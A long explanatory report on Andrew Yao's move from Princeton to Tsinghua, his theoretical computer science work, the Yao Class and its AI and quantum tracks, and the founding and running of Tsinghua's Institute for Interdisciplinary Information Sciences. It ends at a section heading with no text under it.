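# Andrew Yao and Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences

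## Why did Andrew Yao leave Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004?

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao is a computer scientist, the winner of the 2000 A. M. Turing Award, and the head of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His field is theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what can be computed and how much time, memory or communication it requires. He held a chair at Princeton until June 2004. That September he took a post at Tsinghua, where he later started a selective undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, and then IIIS. Much of what is known about the move comes from Tsinghua or from press articles it has reposted on its site, so the source of each claim matters.

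Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946, grew up mostly in Taiwan, and first trained as a physicist, earning a doctorate at Harvard in 1972 under the future Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow. A year later he read a draft of the third volume of Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, a book on algorithms, and could not stop working on its open problems. In *A Journey Through Computer Science* (2022), the text of his Kyoto Prize lecture, Yao describes the change of field as an accident that became an obsession. He quit a postdoctoral job in physics and became a graduate student again at the University of Illinois, where he earned his second doctorate in 1975. According to the CV in Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, he then spent a year in the mathematics department at MIT, taught at Stanford and Berkeley for a decade, and was William and Edna Macaleer Professor at Princeton from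 July 1986 to June 2004.

### The work behind the Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, cited Yao's work on pseudorandom number generation, cryptography and communication complexity. Pseudorandom generators are programs that use a fixed rule to produce output that looks random. In *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001), the ACM explained that their quality had been a matter of empirical opinion until Yao defined it. A generator meets his definition if no test that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no feasible test) can distinguish its output from truly random output.

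Communication complexity is the easiest of the three to grasp in full. Yao introduced it in a 1979 paper. Alice and Bob are in different places, each with a string of n bits, x for Alice and y for Bob, and they want to compute something that depends on both strings. The communication complexity of the problem is the smallest number of bits they must exchange for the worst pair of inputs, no matter how much computing each does alone. Yao's own example of an easy case is finding whether the sum of x and y is odd or even. Two bits are enough, because Alice and Bob each only need to report whether their own number is odd.

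Checking whether x and y are identical is much harder. Alice could send her whole string, which takes n bits, and no fixed procedure that is always right can use fewer. If a procedure never needed more than n − 1 bits, there would be at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible conversations. But there are 2ⁿ strings that Alice and Bob might both hold, so two different strings, a and b, must lead to the same conversation. If Alice then holds a and Bob holds b, at every step Alice sends what she would have sent if both held a, and Bob sends what he would have sent if both held b. The same conversation results, and they wrongly conclude that the strings match.

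If Alice and Bob may use random choices and accept a small risk of error, they can send far fewer bits. Treat the strings as whole numbers. Alice picks a prime p at random from the first n² primes and sends Bob p and the remainder when x is divided by p. Bob checks whether y leaves the same remainder. If x equals y, the remainders always match. If x and y differ, the remainders match only when p divides their difference. That difference is smaller than 2ⁿ, and every prime factor is at least 2, so it has fewer than n distinct prime factors. Fewer than n of the n² primes can therefore give a false match, and the chance of error is below 1/n. Sending p and the remainder takes on the order of log n bits. For two files of a million bits each, this method needs about ninety bits, compared with a million for a procedure that is always right, and its chance of error is less than one in a million.

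The first half of that argument is typical of the field because it rules out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet. Yao had already found a general way to prove such limits for randomised algorithms, which make some of their choices by chance. His 1977 minmax principle treats the problem as a game between one player who picks the algorithm and an adversary who picks the input. By von Neumann's theorem on such games, the expected running time of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input equals the average running time of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of inputs. To prove that no randomised algorithm can be fast, it is therefore enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm is slow on average.

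None of this work had an obvious commercial use in 1979. Yao told his Kyoto audience that he began studying communication because computing was shifting from single mainframes to networks, where moving data often uses the most resources. He said the theory has since been used in areas from chip design to data streaming.

### Yang Chen-Ning and Tsinghua's offer

The physicist Yang Chen-Ning, who shared the 1957 Nobel Prize, was the first to approach Yao about Tsinghua. Since the 1990s Yang had been helping the university build a Center for Advanced Study, which opened in 1997 with him as honorary director and was renamed after him in September 2026. Weng Fan (2026), in her *Address at the Unveiling of Tsinghua's Yang Chen-Ning Institute for Advanced Study*, described the plan as a "special zone" for basic research, a retreat that would free scientists from chasing academic fashion and help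 draw top talent to China. Weng is Yang's widow and was speaking at a ceremony in his honour, but her description fits what happened next. Yang settled in Beijing at the end of 2003, and Yao's first post at Tsinghua was a professorship at the Center. The Kyoto Prize's biography, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, a source outside the university, confirms Yao's appointment.

The fullest account of the approach to Yao is *China: Attract Talent First, and Outstanding Universities Will Follow* (2009), a Chronicle of Higher Education article that Tsinghua reposted. Yang raised the idea of moving with Yao in 2003, and further talks followed. Yao concluded from them that the university cared more about hiring world-class people than about building up any particular subject. "They want to catch up in a global way," he told the Chronicle, so it did not matter where they started. Theoretical computer science had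 not been one of China's target areas, but it became one at Tsinghua because Yao was available.

Tsinghua offered Yao generous funding for a new institute and, by his account, freedom to decide everything from research topics to staff. It formally opened the institute in March 2007 as the Institute for Theoretical Computer Science. The university probably offered him a house as well. China News Service reported in 2017 that Tsinghua built three "masters' residences", for Yang, Yao and the applied mathematician Lin Chia-Chiao, and that Yang had persuaded the other two to come. The article may overstate Yang's role, since it is a breathless defence of him against his online critics. A Beijing newspaper reported the same year only that Yao came on Yang's introduction.

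Howard French reported on the move in The New York Times in October 2005, in *China Luring Scholars to Make Universities Great* (2005), which is available in full in Tsinghua University's copy. French wrote that Tsinghua approached Yao in 2004, a year later than the Chronicle's date, and that Yao "did not hesitate". Both dates could be right if Yang sounded Yao out in 2003 and the university made its offer the year after. Neither French nor the Chronicle gave Yao's salary or the institute's budget, or reported whether Princeton tried to keep him.

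### What Chinese computer science lacked

In an interview with UMagazine, the University of Macau's magazine, apparently in 2012, Yao said he had wanted to quickly build a research team in theory because China was weak in it. He estimated that about a fifth of Turing Awards had gone to work connected with theory, and said there was almost no such work in China. Asked whether the education system was to blame, he pointed instead to research priorities. He said China had long favoured work with immediately visible uses, so its computer science leaned towards engineering, with little attention to scientific foundations.

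He was looking back over eight years, and the diagnosis justifies what he had built in that time. But academics with no stake in his institute were making much the same complaint when he arrived. Ge Jianxiong, a historical geographer at Fudan University in Shanghai, told French that Chinese projects were always short, about three years, and were expected to end in a thick book. Yang Fujia, a former president of Fudan, said that China did not yet have the spirit of Andrew Wiles, who worked for years at Princeton without publishing before he proved Fermat's last theorem. A subject such as communication complexity, which often involves proving that something cannot be done, would fare badly under a demand for quick results, so Yang Chen-Ning's "special zone" seems a sensible place to have put Yao.

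The Chronicle described theoretical computer science as poorly funded in the United States, which must have made Tsinghua's money even more attractive.

### A country buying talent

Yao was one of many scholars China recruited from abroad. French reported that China wanted to turn its top universities into the world's best within a decade and was spending billions of dollars on well-known scholars and first-class laboratories. State financing for higher education had more than doubled since 1998, when Jiang Zemin began the effort, and reached $10.4 billion in 2003. Universities hired leading scientists of Chinese origin who had trained abroad, equipped their laboratories, gave them the brightest students and left them alone. Only a minority got American-style pay, but housing and the low cost of living helped make up the difference. Officials at Peking University said up to 40 per cent of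 its faculty had trained overseas. French could not establish how many people had come in total.

The state chose only about 30 universities for heavy investment, according to French. By contrast, The Chronicle of Higher Education (2006) reported that a typical Chinese university ran on $2 million to $3 million a year, with as many as 40,000 students on a single campus.

Many recruits kept jobs abroad. The geneticist Xu Tian, for example, ran a laboratory at Fudan while still teaching at Yale. Yao gave up his Princeton chair, which made him a more valuable hire, although from January 2005 he also held a professorship-at-large at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, a title Yang also held. In 2008 Tsinghua recruited another Princeton professor, the molecular biologist Shi Yigong. *Fighting Trend, China Is Luring Scientists Home* (LaFraniere, 2010) reported that Shi turned down a $10 million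 research grant to go.

French's sources had doubts about the whole campaign. Richard Levin, then president of Yale, thought the top Chinese universities had expanded too fast and were diluting their quality. Yang Fujia feared that without more academic freedom, prominent scholars would leave in frustration after a year or two, though Yao stayed.

### Patriotism and the other reasons

When French asked about his motives, Yao said that patriotism had "something to do with it", and added, "I just cannot imagine going anywhere else, even if the conditions were equal." His mention of conditions suggests that they mattered too. Four years later, he talked to the Chronicle mostly about the conditions. He said China was exciting for scientists "who have vision", and that he could do things there that Princeton would never have allowed, such as picking twenty students and teaching them at double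 speed. He hoped that his own students would decide to stay in China "rationally, and not because of their patriotism".

Official accounts now attribute the move to patriotism. Wilson Khor, in a profile for Tsinghua's website, wrote that Yao gave up a comfortable life abroad to return to his "motherland", moved by affection for China and a "fearless spirit", and that he aimed to build a world-class undergraduate education. The claim about his aim is wrong, or at least reverses the order of events. Yao told French in 2005 that he had expected to concentrate on a doctoral programme and took up undergraduate teaching only after he found the basics surprisingly weak. "Return" is also a loose description, since his family left Shanghai soon after his birth and his whole academic career had been in the United States.

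Yao himself told an American newspaper, a year after he arrived at Tsinghua, that patriotism was one of his motives. The official accounts mainly leave out his other reasons: the funding, the free hand and the chance to start a field more or less from nothing. His own emphasis has varied with the occasion. His Kyoto lecture mentions the move in half a sentence and gives no reason for it. In a February 2017 statement, he spoke of returning to the motherland to join an epoch-making effort to make China strong in science and technology.

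A change of citizenship prompted that statement. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had elected Yao a foreign member in 2004, the year he moved. Lei Jia (2017), in *Yang Chen-Ning and Andrew Yao Respond on Why They Gave Up Foreign Citizenship*, reported that both men had given up their US citizenship and asked the Academy at the end of 2016 to make them full members. No foreign member had ever asked for this, and the Academy had to write a procedure for it. The Academy moved their names to its list of full members on 21 February 2017, though Tsinghua's CV dates Yao's full membership to 2016. Yang said he renounced his US citizenship on 1 April 2015. Yao's date is less certain. Baidu Baike's entry on him gives 2016 and Chinese Wikipedia gives 2015, while Lei's report shows only that he renounced before he applied. Yao said he was proud to be "one hundred per cent Chinese" again.

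In June 2024, Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao about his twenty years at Tsinghua and praised him for turning his love of country into service to it, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Replies to Andrew Yao* (2024).

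## How do the Yao Class and the AI Class work, and what have they produced?

Yao told UMagazine that after deciding to start with undergraduates, he and his colleagues held a second round of recruitment among students Tsinghua had already admitted. They picked thirty by examination in the week the freshmen arrived.

The Yao Class began as the Microsoft Special Pilot CS Class. According to Tsinghua University's *Professor Andrew Chi Chih Yao* (2007), it came out of talks between Yao and Shen Xiangyang, the president of Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing. Its researchers taught the class with Yao and other Tsinghua professors. The eight core courses were all in English, and Yao made students write up their exercises in LaTeX, the typesetting software mathematicians use. He said he wanted "world-level talents in computer science instead of mere programmers".

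That profile dates the class to 2006, while Tsinghua now gives 2005. Yao seems to have started in 2005 with students who were already at Tsinghua and first enrolled freshmen directly in 2006, which would explain both dates. The first students had entered the university in 2004, and one of them, Lou Tiancheng, recalled spending more than a year in the computer science department before he joined. The examination in arrival week was probably for students enrolled directly as freshmen.

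### From the entrance test to the thesis

Tsinghua recruits some of the class through the academic olympiads, national and international school contests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Others apply after the gaokao, China's university entrance examination. Tsinghua's *Yao Class and AI Class Application Guide 2019* describes the second route. Applicants had to have taken the science papers, put Tsinghua as their first choice and expect a score high enough to get in anyway. They applied online by 2 July. Experts read the applications and announced a shortlist on 5 July, and the shortlisted students took written tests and were interviewed from 7 to 9 July. There were 25 places. The 2023 rules kept the same sequence and added AI and quantum information to the interests applicants should have.

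Tsinghua's 2023 study plan requires 151 credits for the four-year degree: 47 in general education (including 18 in political theory and 4 in military training), 69 in the subject itself, and 35 for practical work, research and the thesis. Students must also pass a swimming test to graduate.

The first year is mostly mathematics and physics: calculus, linear algebra, abstract algebra and a physics course in English. Students also take an introduction to computing or AI. The load is heavy, with 29 credits recommended in the spring term alone. Algorithm design and the theory of computation, the subjects closest to Yao's own work, follow in the second year. Most remaining courses fall in the autumn of the third year, because the plan sets aside the spring for study abroad. A five-credit research project fills the summer. The fourth year has no lecture courses in the subject, only nine credits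 of research in the autumn and a fifteen-credit thesis in the spring.

Students start research early. Each has a supervisor from the first year, and a few especially promising students join a "pre-research" programme, in which they work on the institute's own projects with one-to-one supervision. The best of these can enter the institute's graduate school without an examination. For the final year, Tsinghua's 2021 guide lists placements at Princeton, MIT, Google, Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua itself.

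It is less clear how many students now go abroad for the exchange term. The 2021 and 2022 guides both put the figure at 100 per cent of third-years. The 2023 guide dropped the percentage and promised only full funding for third-years who go. But the institute's current page, *Yao Class*, again says all students take part in an exchange at some point in the degree.

In the 2019 guide, several former students described the teaching. Danqi Chen, who entered in 2008, said the theory courses were about as hard as graduate courses abroad and put a lot of weight on homework. Wu Yi, who entered in 2010, said Yao had cut courses he found pointless so that the rest could go deeper and students had time to think. Lou remembered textbooks from MIT and classmates who worked hard enough to make discussion worthwhile. These testimonials come from an admissions brochure, but they agree on the details and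 fit the published plan.

Yao was in his seventies and still teaching undergraduates in 2020. He taught two courses that year, one of them new. According to the institute's 2020 annual report, he tested the online classroom software nearly ten times before the pandemic term began, sometimes late into the night.

### A second class for AI

Tsinghua announced the AI Class on 18 May 2019, at its open day for prospective undergraduates. Yao was chair professor and Longbo Huang, an associate professor at the institute, was programme director. Yuying Chang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Class Launched in Tsinghua*, put the first intake at 30 students, though the application guide a month later listed 25 places.

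Yao argued that AI needed a separate class because it is more than a branch of computer science. In a People's Daily interview, which Tsinghua excerpted in the 2019 guide, he said that studying AI means asking what human intelligence is, and so involves philosophy, neuroscience, psychology and sociology. He also saw a chance for China to start level with other countries, or ahead of them, in a field that might change the world. He expected ethical and legal problems, for example with self-driving cars, but was confident that people were intelligent enough to control the technology.

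The AI Class required 150 credits and the Yao Class 153, and students in both took the same calculus, algebra and physics, along with algorithm design and the theory of computation. Under the Yao Class plan from this period, students then took operating systems, distributed computing, game theory and quantum computer science. Machine learning was one of four courses from which they chose two, so they could graduate without taking it.

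Under the AI Class plan, students began studying AI in their first term and had to take machine learning. They chose three more courses from deep learning, computer vision, data mining and natural language processing. In the third year they did a six-credit project called "AI+X", in which they applied AI to a problem from another discipline. The project was meant to give the other field a tool and to teach students something about AI as they tried to make it work there. Tsinghua promised every student an internship with an AI company. Students in either class could apply to switch to the other in the second year.

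### Three classes become one

Yao added a third class on 24 May 2021, for quantum information, the study of how to compute and communicate using the physics of very small systems. In *Tsinghua Launches Quantum Information Class*, Chang (2021) reported that the class would take 20 students and that the physicist Luming Duan would direct it. It was Tsinghua's first undergraduate programme in the field, according to the institute's 2021 annual report. Its study plan was the longest of the three at 156 credits.

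The arrangement lasted fifteen months. In August 2022 Tsinghua merged the three classes under the name Yao Class and turned their subjects into tracks. All students now take the same courses in algebra, calculus, physics and introductory computer systems, and then about 40 credits in their track's subject. The tracks share some of these later courses.

| Track | Main requirements in the 2023 plan |
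|---|---|
| Computer science | Algorithm design, theory of computation, quantum computer science and numerical analysis; two courses on computer systems; three from game theory, cryptography, quantum communication, machine learning and graphics |
| AI | Algorithm design, theory of computation, probability, machine learning, deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing; the AI+X project |
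| Quantum information | Quantum computer science, probability and two laboratory courses; a course joining quantum computing to another field; at least 16 credits from a list that includes algorithm design and electrodynamics |

Tsinghua said the change would give students a broader grounding and help them choose a specialism better. That fits poorly with its insistence a year earlier that quantum information needed its own specialised training. The change also went against Yao's 2019 argument for treating AI as a separate subject, at least in how the university grouped its students. The university kept the AI curriculum and made it stricter, so deep learning, vision and language processing are now all compulsory for students on that track.

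### What became of the graduates

Nearly all the figures on graduates come from Tsinghua. According to its 2024 guide, 36 of the 587 graduates in 16 cohorts held academic posts. A doctorate and the search for a post take six years or more, so most of those 36 must come from the roughly 300 who had graduated by 2019, which suggests that about one in ten became an academic. By the end of 2023, students had produced 485 recorded papers as undergraduates, 376 of them with a student as corresponding or main author.

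The total of 587 probably includes some students from the AI Class, whose first intake was due to graduate in 2023. The 2022 guide gave a total of 495 graduates, so the next cohort added 92, about twice as many as each of the previous two.

Two of the institute's web pages give different totals for the students it has trained. One lists more than 600 undergraduates, 167 PhDs and 85 master's graduates by January 2024. The other, which is undated, lists "360+" undergraduates and "660+" graduate students. The figure of 360 undergraduates can't be current, because the Yao Class had already produced 407 graduates by 2020. The second page probably has the labels swapped, since 660 undergraduates and 360 graduate students would fit the first page's figures as a slightly later count.

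Danqi Chen is one of the best-known academics among them. She took her doctorate at Stanford in 2018 and then joined the faculty at Princeton, the university Yao had left. In 2022 she won a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for promising young scientists. Rong Ge of Duke, Tengyu Ma of Stanford and Yuanzhi Li of Carnegie Mellon have won it too, and the institute counts five winners in all. Only researchers at American and Canadian institutions are eligible, so the award can't be used to measure the success of graduates who returned to China.

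Lou Tiancheng stayed at Tsinghua for his doctorate, worked on self-driving cars at Google and Baidu, and co-founded the self-driving company Pony.ai, where he became chief technology officer. Three others, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, founded Megvii in October 2011, which grew into one of China's largest facial recognition companies. Another graduate, Hu Yuanming, wrote Taichi, a programming language for computer graphics, during his doctorate at MIT and returned to China to build a company based on it.

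*A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China's AI ambitions* (2022), an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, credited the class with a "profound impact" on China's technology pioneers.

### How much did the teaching add?

These careers don't show how good the teaching is, because the students were exceptional before they arrived. Yang Mu had won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and Tang Wenbin had won gold at the national equivalent. Such students would probably have done well in Tsinghua's ordinary computer science department, or almost anywhere else.

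Yao has more or less made this point himself. In the 2019 interview he said that he had taught undergraduates at the most famous universities in America, and that no other university in the world had students of such quality. He said that if you put "genius-type" students together and train them well, healthy competition between them produces a real "genius class". On this view, the other students are a large part of what the class offers. He may well be right, which would make the effect of the courses even harder to isolate.

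Comparing applicants who only just pass the July tests with those who only just fail would help answer this question. Those who fail can still enter other Tsinghua departments if their gaokao scores are high enough. The two groups should be nearly identical in ability, so a lasting difference in their later careers would be good evidence that the class itself matters. With about 25 places a year, it would take many cohorts to detect anything but a large effect, and the result wouldn't separate the teaching from the classmates, the funding and the famous name. Tsinghua presumably has the scores, but its guides and annual reports don't include this comparison.

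The best evidence for the teaching suggests that the class gives able students an early start, a much weaker claim than Tsinghua's slogan of "the best undergraduates and the best undergraduate education". Lou, who had also studied in the ordinary department, found the class's courses, teachers and even homework closer to international standards. The undergraduate papers also suggest that early supervision works, since few students anywhere could produce such work without joining a research group.

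### Who benefits?

The same testimonials can also support the view that the class is elitist. Wu Yi said that students in other departments might not get the chance to do research so early. Zhou Dong, who entered in 2008, said the class had more opportunities and a bigger stage. Tsinghua gives these advantages to roughly three per cent of its undergraduates, who were already among the strongest in the country.

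In 1978, Chinese universities began setting up an earlier kind of special class, "youth classes" for gifted teenagers. Students in the first class were 14 on average. By 2001 only three universities still had youth classes. In December 2025 a Chongqing newspaper blamed the decline on excessive public attention, the uneven quality of the intake and harm to the students' psychological development. The Yao Class avoids part of the problem by taking students at the usual age, but it has always courted public attention.

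Yao's best answer is that good teachers were scarce. He told UMagazine that the top American universities have so many leading scholars that students can find good teachers for themselves, but that China's conditions were different and it could not simply copy them. He also thought that a country gains an advantage by making the best use of its talent. This was a reasonable argument in 2005 for concentrating a few good teachers on a few students. It is weaker now that Tsinghua has many more good teachers, partly thanks to Yao. The class has begun to share its teaching a little, hosting a summer school in 2025 for 43 undergraduates from Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

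A more common worry in China is that the country trains its best students for foreign universities. Only the 2021 guide gives a full breakdown of where graduates went. Of the 407 graduates up to 2020, 248 (61 per cent) went to graduate school in places such as the United States, Singapore, France and Hong Kong. Another 73 stayed at the institute, 34 went to other parts of Tsinghua or to Peking University, and 52 took jobs in computing or government. Later guides say only that the great majority continued their studies.

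China Daily reported that 15.6 per cent of all Tsinghua undergraduates who graduated in 2023 went abroad for further study. The gap between this and the Yao Class figure looks enormous, but the two figures cover different years. Going abroad used to be much more common. In *The United States has lost its charm, maybe forever*, Dannie Peng cites Shi Yigong's figure that about 1,600 of Tsinghua's 2,251 graduates of 1989 went to the United States and stayed. Peng attributes the more recent fall to the pandemic and worsening US-China relations. Most of the Yao Class's 407 graduates finished before either had much effect.

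Yao had intended his students to go to American universities. When he arrived at Tsinghua, he spent heavily on conferences and exchanges, partly to build a "brand" that would make those universities eager to take them. By about 2012, he thought every good computer science department in the United States knew the Yao Class.

How many graduates come back matters more for China, but none of the guides gives a number. Tsinghua has said on its WeChat account that most of its graduates who finished their studies abroad over the past twenty years had returned to the mainland, but that covers the entire university. The guides' lists of academics provide some evidence. Of the 36 academics in the 2024 guide, nearly 20 worked in mainland China or Hong Kong, though some of those had never left. The 2023 guide lists 14 academics who took their doctorates abroad, and only five of them had posts in mainland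 China or Hong Kong, but that list is hand-picked and perhaps favours famous foreign universities. Those who returned include people Yao would have wanted, such as Wu Yi, who came back from Berkeley to teach at the institute, and Shi Li, who left a post at Buffalo for Nanjing University.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the firms named there. The department accused the company of taking part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii said there were no grounds for the decision. It would be unfair to blame an undergraduate course for what a company did years after its founders left. But Tsinghua claims credit for Megvii, and in 2024 it was still presenting the company to applicants as a success without mentioning the blacklist. Under the 2023 study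 plan, graduates are expected to understand professional ethics, but none of its computing and AI courses is devoted to the subject.

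## How was the institute set up, and who runs it?

Yao started his undergraduate class before he formally had an institute to run it from. The timeline on Tsinghua IIIS's website dates the Institute for Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) to 2007, the year it formally opened. But in a January speech, *Prof. Yao's Remark at the Inauguration Ceremony of IIIS and CQI* (2011), Yao said ITCS had developed "over the past six years", which suggests it began in 2005. He was probably counting from when he began gathering a theory group at Tsinghua.

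Yao and his colleagues then worked to make the group known abroad. They launched China Theory Week in 2007, and in 2009 they held a symposium on the future of Chinese computer science that seven Turing Award winners attended. In June 2010 they opened a research centre with MIT and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Two months later an international committee reviewed computer science at Tsinghua. Tsinghua CQI's *IIIS and CQI Inaugurated at Tsinghua University* (2011) reports that Gu Binglin, then Tsinghua's president, said at a celebration that the progress of ITCS had impressed the committee.

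Tsinghua established IIIS on 30 December 2010. Gu and Yao unveiled its plaque on 15 January 2011, along with one for a new Center for Quantum Information (CQI). The ceremony probably explains why IIIS now gives its founding year as 2011. Gu (2011), in *President Gu's Remark at the Inauguration Ceremony of IIIS and CQI*, credited Yao with initiating the institute.

### The centres under the umbrella

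IIIS began as an umbrella for ITCS, which worked on the border between theoretical computer science and mathematics, and CQI, which did the same for computing and physics. It also hosted the centre with MIT and Hong Kong, and was about to add a Joint Center for Quantum Information with the University of Michigan. Michigan was a natural partner because Luming Duan, who later directed Tsinghua's quantum undergraduate class, was a professor there and from 2011 also held a Tsinghua chair named after Yao.

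Neither joint centre seems to be active now. IIIS's annual reports for 2019 and 2023 don't mention them, although Tsinghua does not appear to have announced that either closed. The 2019 report says Duan gave up his Michigan chair in 2018 to work full time in Beijing, so the Michigan centre lost its obvious link. Some contacts have continued without the centres. IIIS took 18 summer exchange students from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2019, and Yao Class students spent the spring of 2023 doing research at MIT.

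ITCS is also missing from Tsinghua University's current description of IIIS, which lists three fields of work (computer science, quantum information and AI) and includes CQI as a research centre.

### Yao's case for crossing disciplines

In his speech at the launch, Yao predicted that the critical advances of the next thirty years would come from the interaction between information science and other disciplines, but he did not mention AI. The previous thirty years had produced the Internet and high-performance computers.

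Most of his evidence was about who else was investing. James Simons, a mathematician who had made a fortune as a fund manager, had urged the US Congress to pay for graduate fellowships in mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science. Simons had also proposed a ten-year research centre with $6 million a year, and universities were competing for it. Quantum centres had opened in America, Europe, Canada and Singapore. This evidence showed that funders believed in these fields, but it didn't show that crossing disciplines leads to discoveries.

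In its report of the ceremony, Tsinghua CQI says Yao argued in his speech that information science needed new foundations, and that contact with other disciplines was the most effective way to find them. This is a better argument, but in the published texts of the two speeches, only Gu makes it.

CQI's work with trapped ions is a reasonable test of the prediction. An ion is a charged atom, so researchers can hold it in place with electric fields and use it as a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. CQI's first ion laboratory was still working towards a single qubit in about 2012, and by the end of 2017 it could control five ions individually. In the 2023 annual report, Tsinghua University described a much larger experiment by Duan's group. The group trapped and cooled 512 ions in a flat crystal, then used a crystal of 300 to simulate the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which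 each particle points up or down and influences the others.

Lasers made the ions influence one another through their shared vibrations. The group slowly brought the system to a state close to its lowest energy, read the direction of each ion separately, and calculated how strongly each of the nearly 45,000 pairs among the 300 ions was correlated. Earlier teams had simulated such systems with a few dozen ions in a line, or with about 200 in a flat crystal that they could not read one by one. Three hundred particles that can each point up or down have 2³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a 91-digit number, which is too many for any ordinary computer to work through.

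Yao's prediction holds up fairly well here, because quantum simulation depends on both physics and the theory of computation. The case for putting both fields in one institute is weaker, because trapping and cooling ions is atomic physics, which a strong physics department could have done. A more modest result from the same year is closer to what Yao had in mind. Sun Luyan's group, which builds superconducting circuits, and Deng Dongling's, which studies quantum machine learning, trained a neural network on a six-qubit chip using a quantum version of the method that trains ordinary networks.

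### Forty teachers

IIIS is small for Tsinghua, with 57 staff at the end of 2023: 40 teachers, 4 laboratory staff and 13 administrators. At the end of 2024, Tsinghua University (2025) counted 105 teachers in the computer science department, 122 in electronic engineering and 38 in the School of Software. IIIS is outside the School of Information Science and Technology, which contains those departments.

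The Yao Class is known for close supervision, but IIIS does not seem to have unusually many teachers for its number of undergraduates. The School of Information Science and Technology had 2,725 undergraduates and 500 teachers, or between five and six undergraduates per teacher. IIIS admitted 86 undergraduates in 2023 and, if that was a typical year, had eight or nine per teacher.

IIIS has teachers in both physics and computing. Eight of its physicists and twelve computing supervisors took part in its 2023 summer camps for students considering graduate school. The computing supervisors worked on subjects such as AI, cryptography, databases and graphics.

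IIIS says it has more than thirty "high-level overseas talents" on its faculty. Many are probably Chinese scientists who trained or worked abroad. It hired four such assistant professors in 2019, two of them Yao Class graduates. In 2023 it selected three more young scientists from overseas, again including two Yao Class graduates. Zheng Shuran, who joined in 2023, went from the Yao Class to a doctorate at Harvard and a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon. Wu Yi was a researcher at OpenAI when he gave a talk at IIIS in October 2019, shortly before he joined.

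These returns delighted Yao. According to a Chinese saying, raising people takes a hundred years, but he told a Tsinghua ceremony in 2019 that with enough determination it could bear fruit in ten. An institute that hires many of its own former students may end up with people who think alike, though years spent at foreign universities and companies reduce that risk.

New faculty usually start as assistant professors and must pass a review to get tenure. Sun passed his in 2019. In 2023, four faculty members became tenured full professors and one became a tenured associate professor. The four full professors were appointed at a university-wide ceremony, which suggests that IIIS uses Tsinghua's ordinary academic ranks.

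It is harder to find out how IIIS judges candidates. Its annual reports list the people who were promoted, but not the criteria or the number who failed, so we cannot tell whether tenure is harder to get there than in the computer science department.

### Money and Xi's letter

There appears to be no public figure for IIIS's total budget. At the launch, Sun Jiaguang, a vice-president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (the state's main funder of basic research), spoke of "substantial support from the central budget" for Yao's team. Tsinghua IIIS lists the state projects that ITCS held, without giving sums: two under the 973 Program for basic research, one under the 863 Program for high technology, eight from the Foundation, and one from a joint fund.

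By 2023 IIIS had 37 projects under way, some for the state and some under contract to other organisations. They included major national projects in AI and quantum computing, and IIIS was also helping to build national laboratories in Hefei and Shanghai. The annual reports contain very little financial information, but the 2019 report lists a total of 364,000 yuan in Yao Class scholarships, half of it from awards named after Baidu, Huawei and the investment firm Ubiquant.

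In June 2024, Xi Jinping replied to a letter in which Yao had declared that he was determined to serve the country through science. According to Xinhua, Xi asked Yao to keep exploring ways for China to train innovative people itself, to promote work across disciplines, and to build a high-level base for training and research. The aim was to make China self-reliant in science and technology.

Xi's first request fits awkwardly with the Yao Class's record, since most of its early graduates left mainland China for graduate school. Yao had been arguing for the second since 2011. Xinhua's account of the letter mentions no money or new powers, and Tsinghua had already created its College of AI in April, before the letter. The letter's value to Yao was more likely political, since officials deciding whether to support his projects would know that the country's leader had praised him.

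Yao told China Daily in written answers that he was "extremely excited" by the letter (Zhao, 2024, *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*). He called contributing to China's rejuvenation the greatest honour of his life. He also mildly criticised China's AI research, saying its original advances had not yet formed a steady stream or led to major breakthroughs.

### The institutes in Nanjing, Xi'an and Shanghai

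Yao has also set up several institutes outside Beijing. TIME (2024) credited him with four AI institutes across China since 2018, without naming them. Three are identifiable: the Turing AI Institute of Nanjing and an institute in Xi'an, both from 2018, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, from 2020, which uses Yao's Chinese given name.

Tsinghua and the city of Xi'an together founded the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Core Technology, with Yao as its head. Yuan reported in *Xi'an Jiaotong University sets up Turing Research Center for Interdisciplinary Information Science* that its researchers came mainly from universities, including Tsinghua and Xi'an Jiaotong. They joined several small chips in one package to make a chip that speeds up AI calculations, and several companies signed an agreement to develop products based on this approach. The city wanted research to help local industry,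 and the institute gave Tsinghua's researchers a place to turn their work into products.

Yao opened a forum on robotics and AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, as head of both IIIS and the Qi Zhi Institute. Eleven other IIIS teachers spoke at the forum. The Nanjing and Xi'an institutes have also supported IIIS financially, at least on a small scale, by helping pay for its first student festival in December 2023. The festival was called CháGPT, after the Chinese word for tea, because students and staff call IIIS the "tea garden".

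In 2019 IIIS said that support from the governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Xi'an was helping it build a new kind of cooperation between government, industry and universities. It did not explain the terms, so it is still unclear, for example, who pays a Tsinghua professor for work done at the institutes in Xi'an or Shanghai, and who owns the resulting patents.

### What a dean decides

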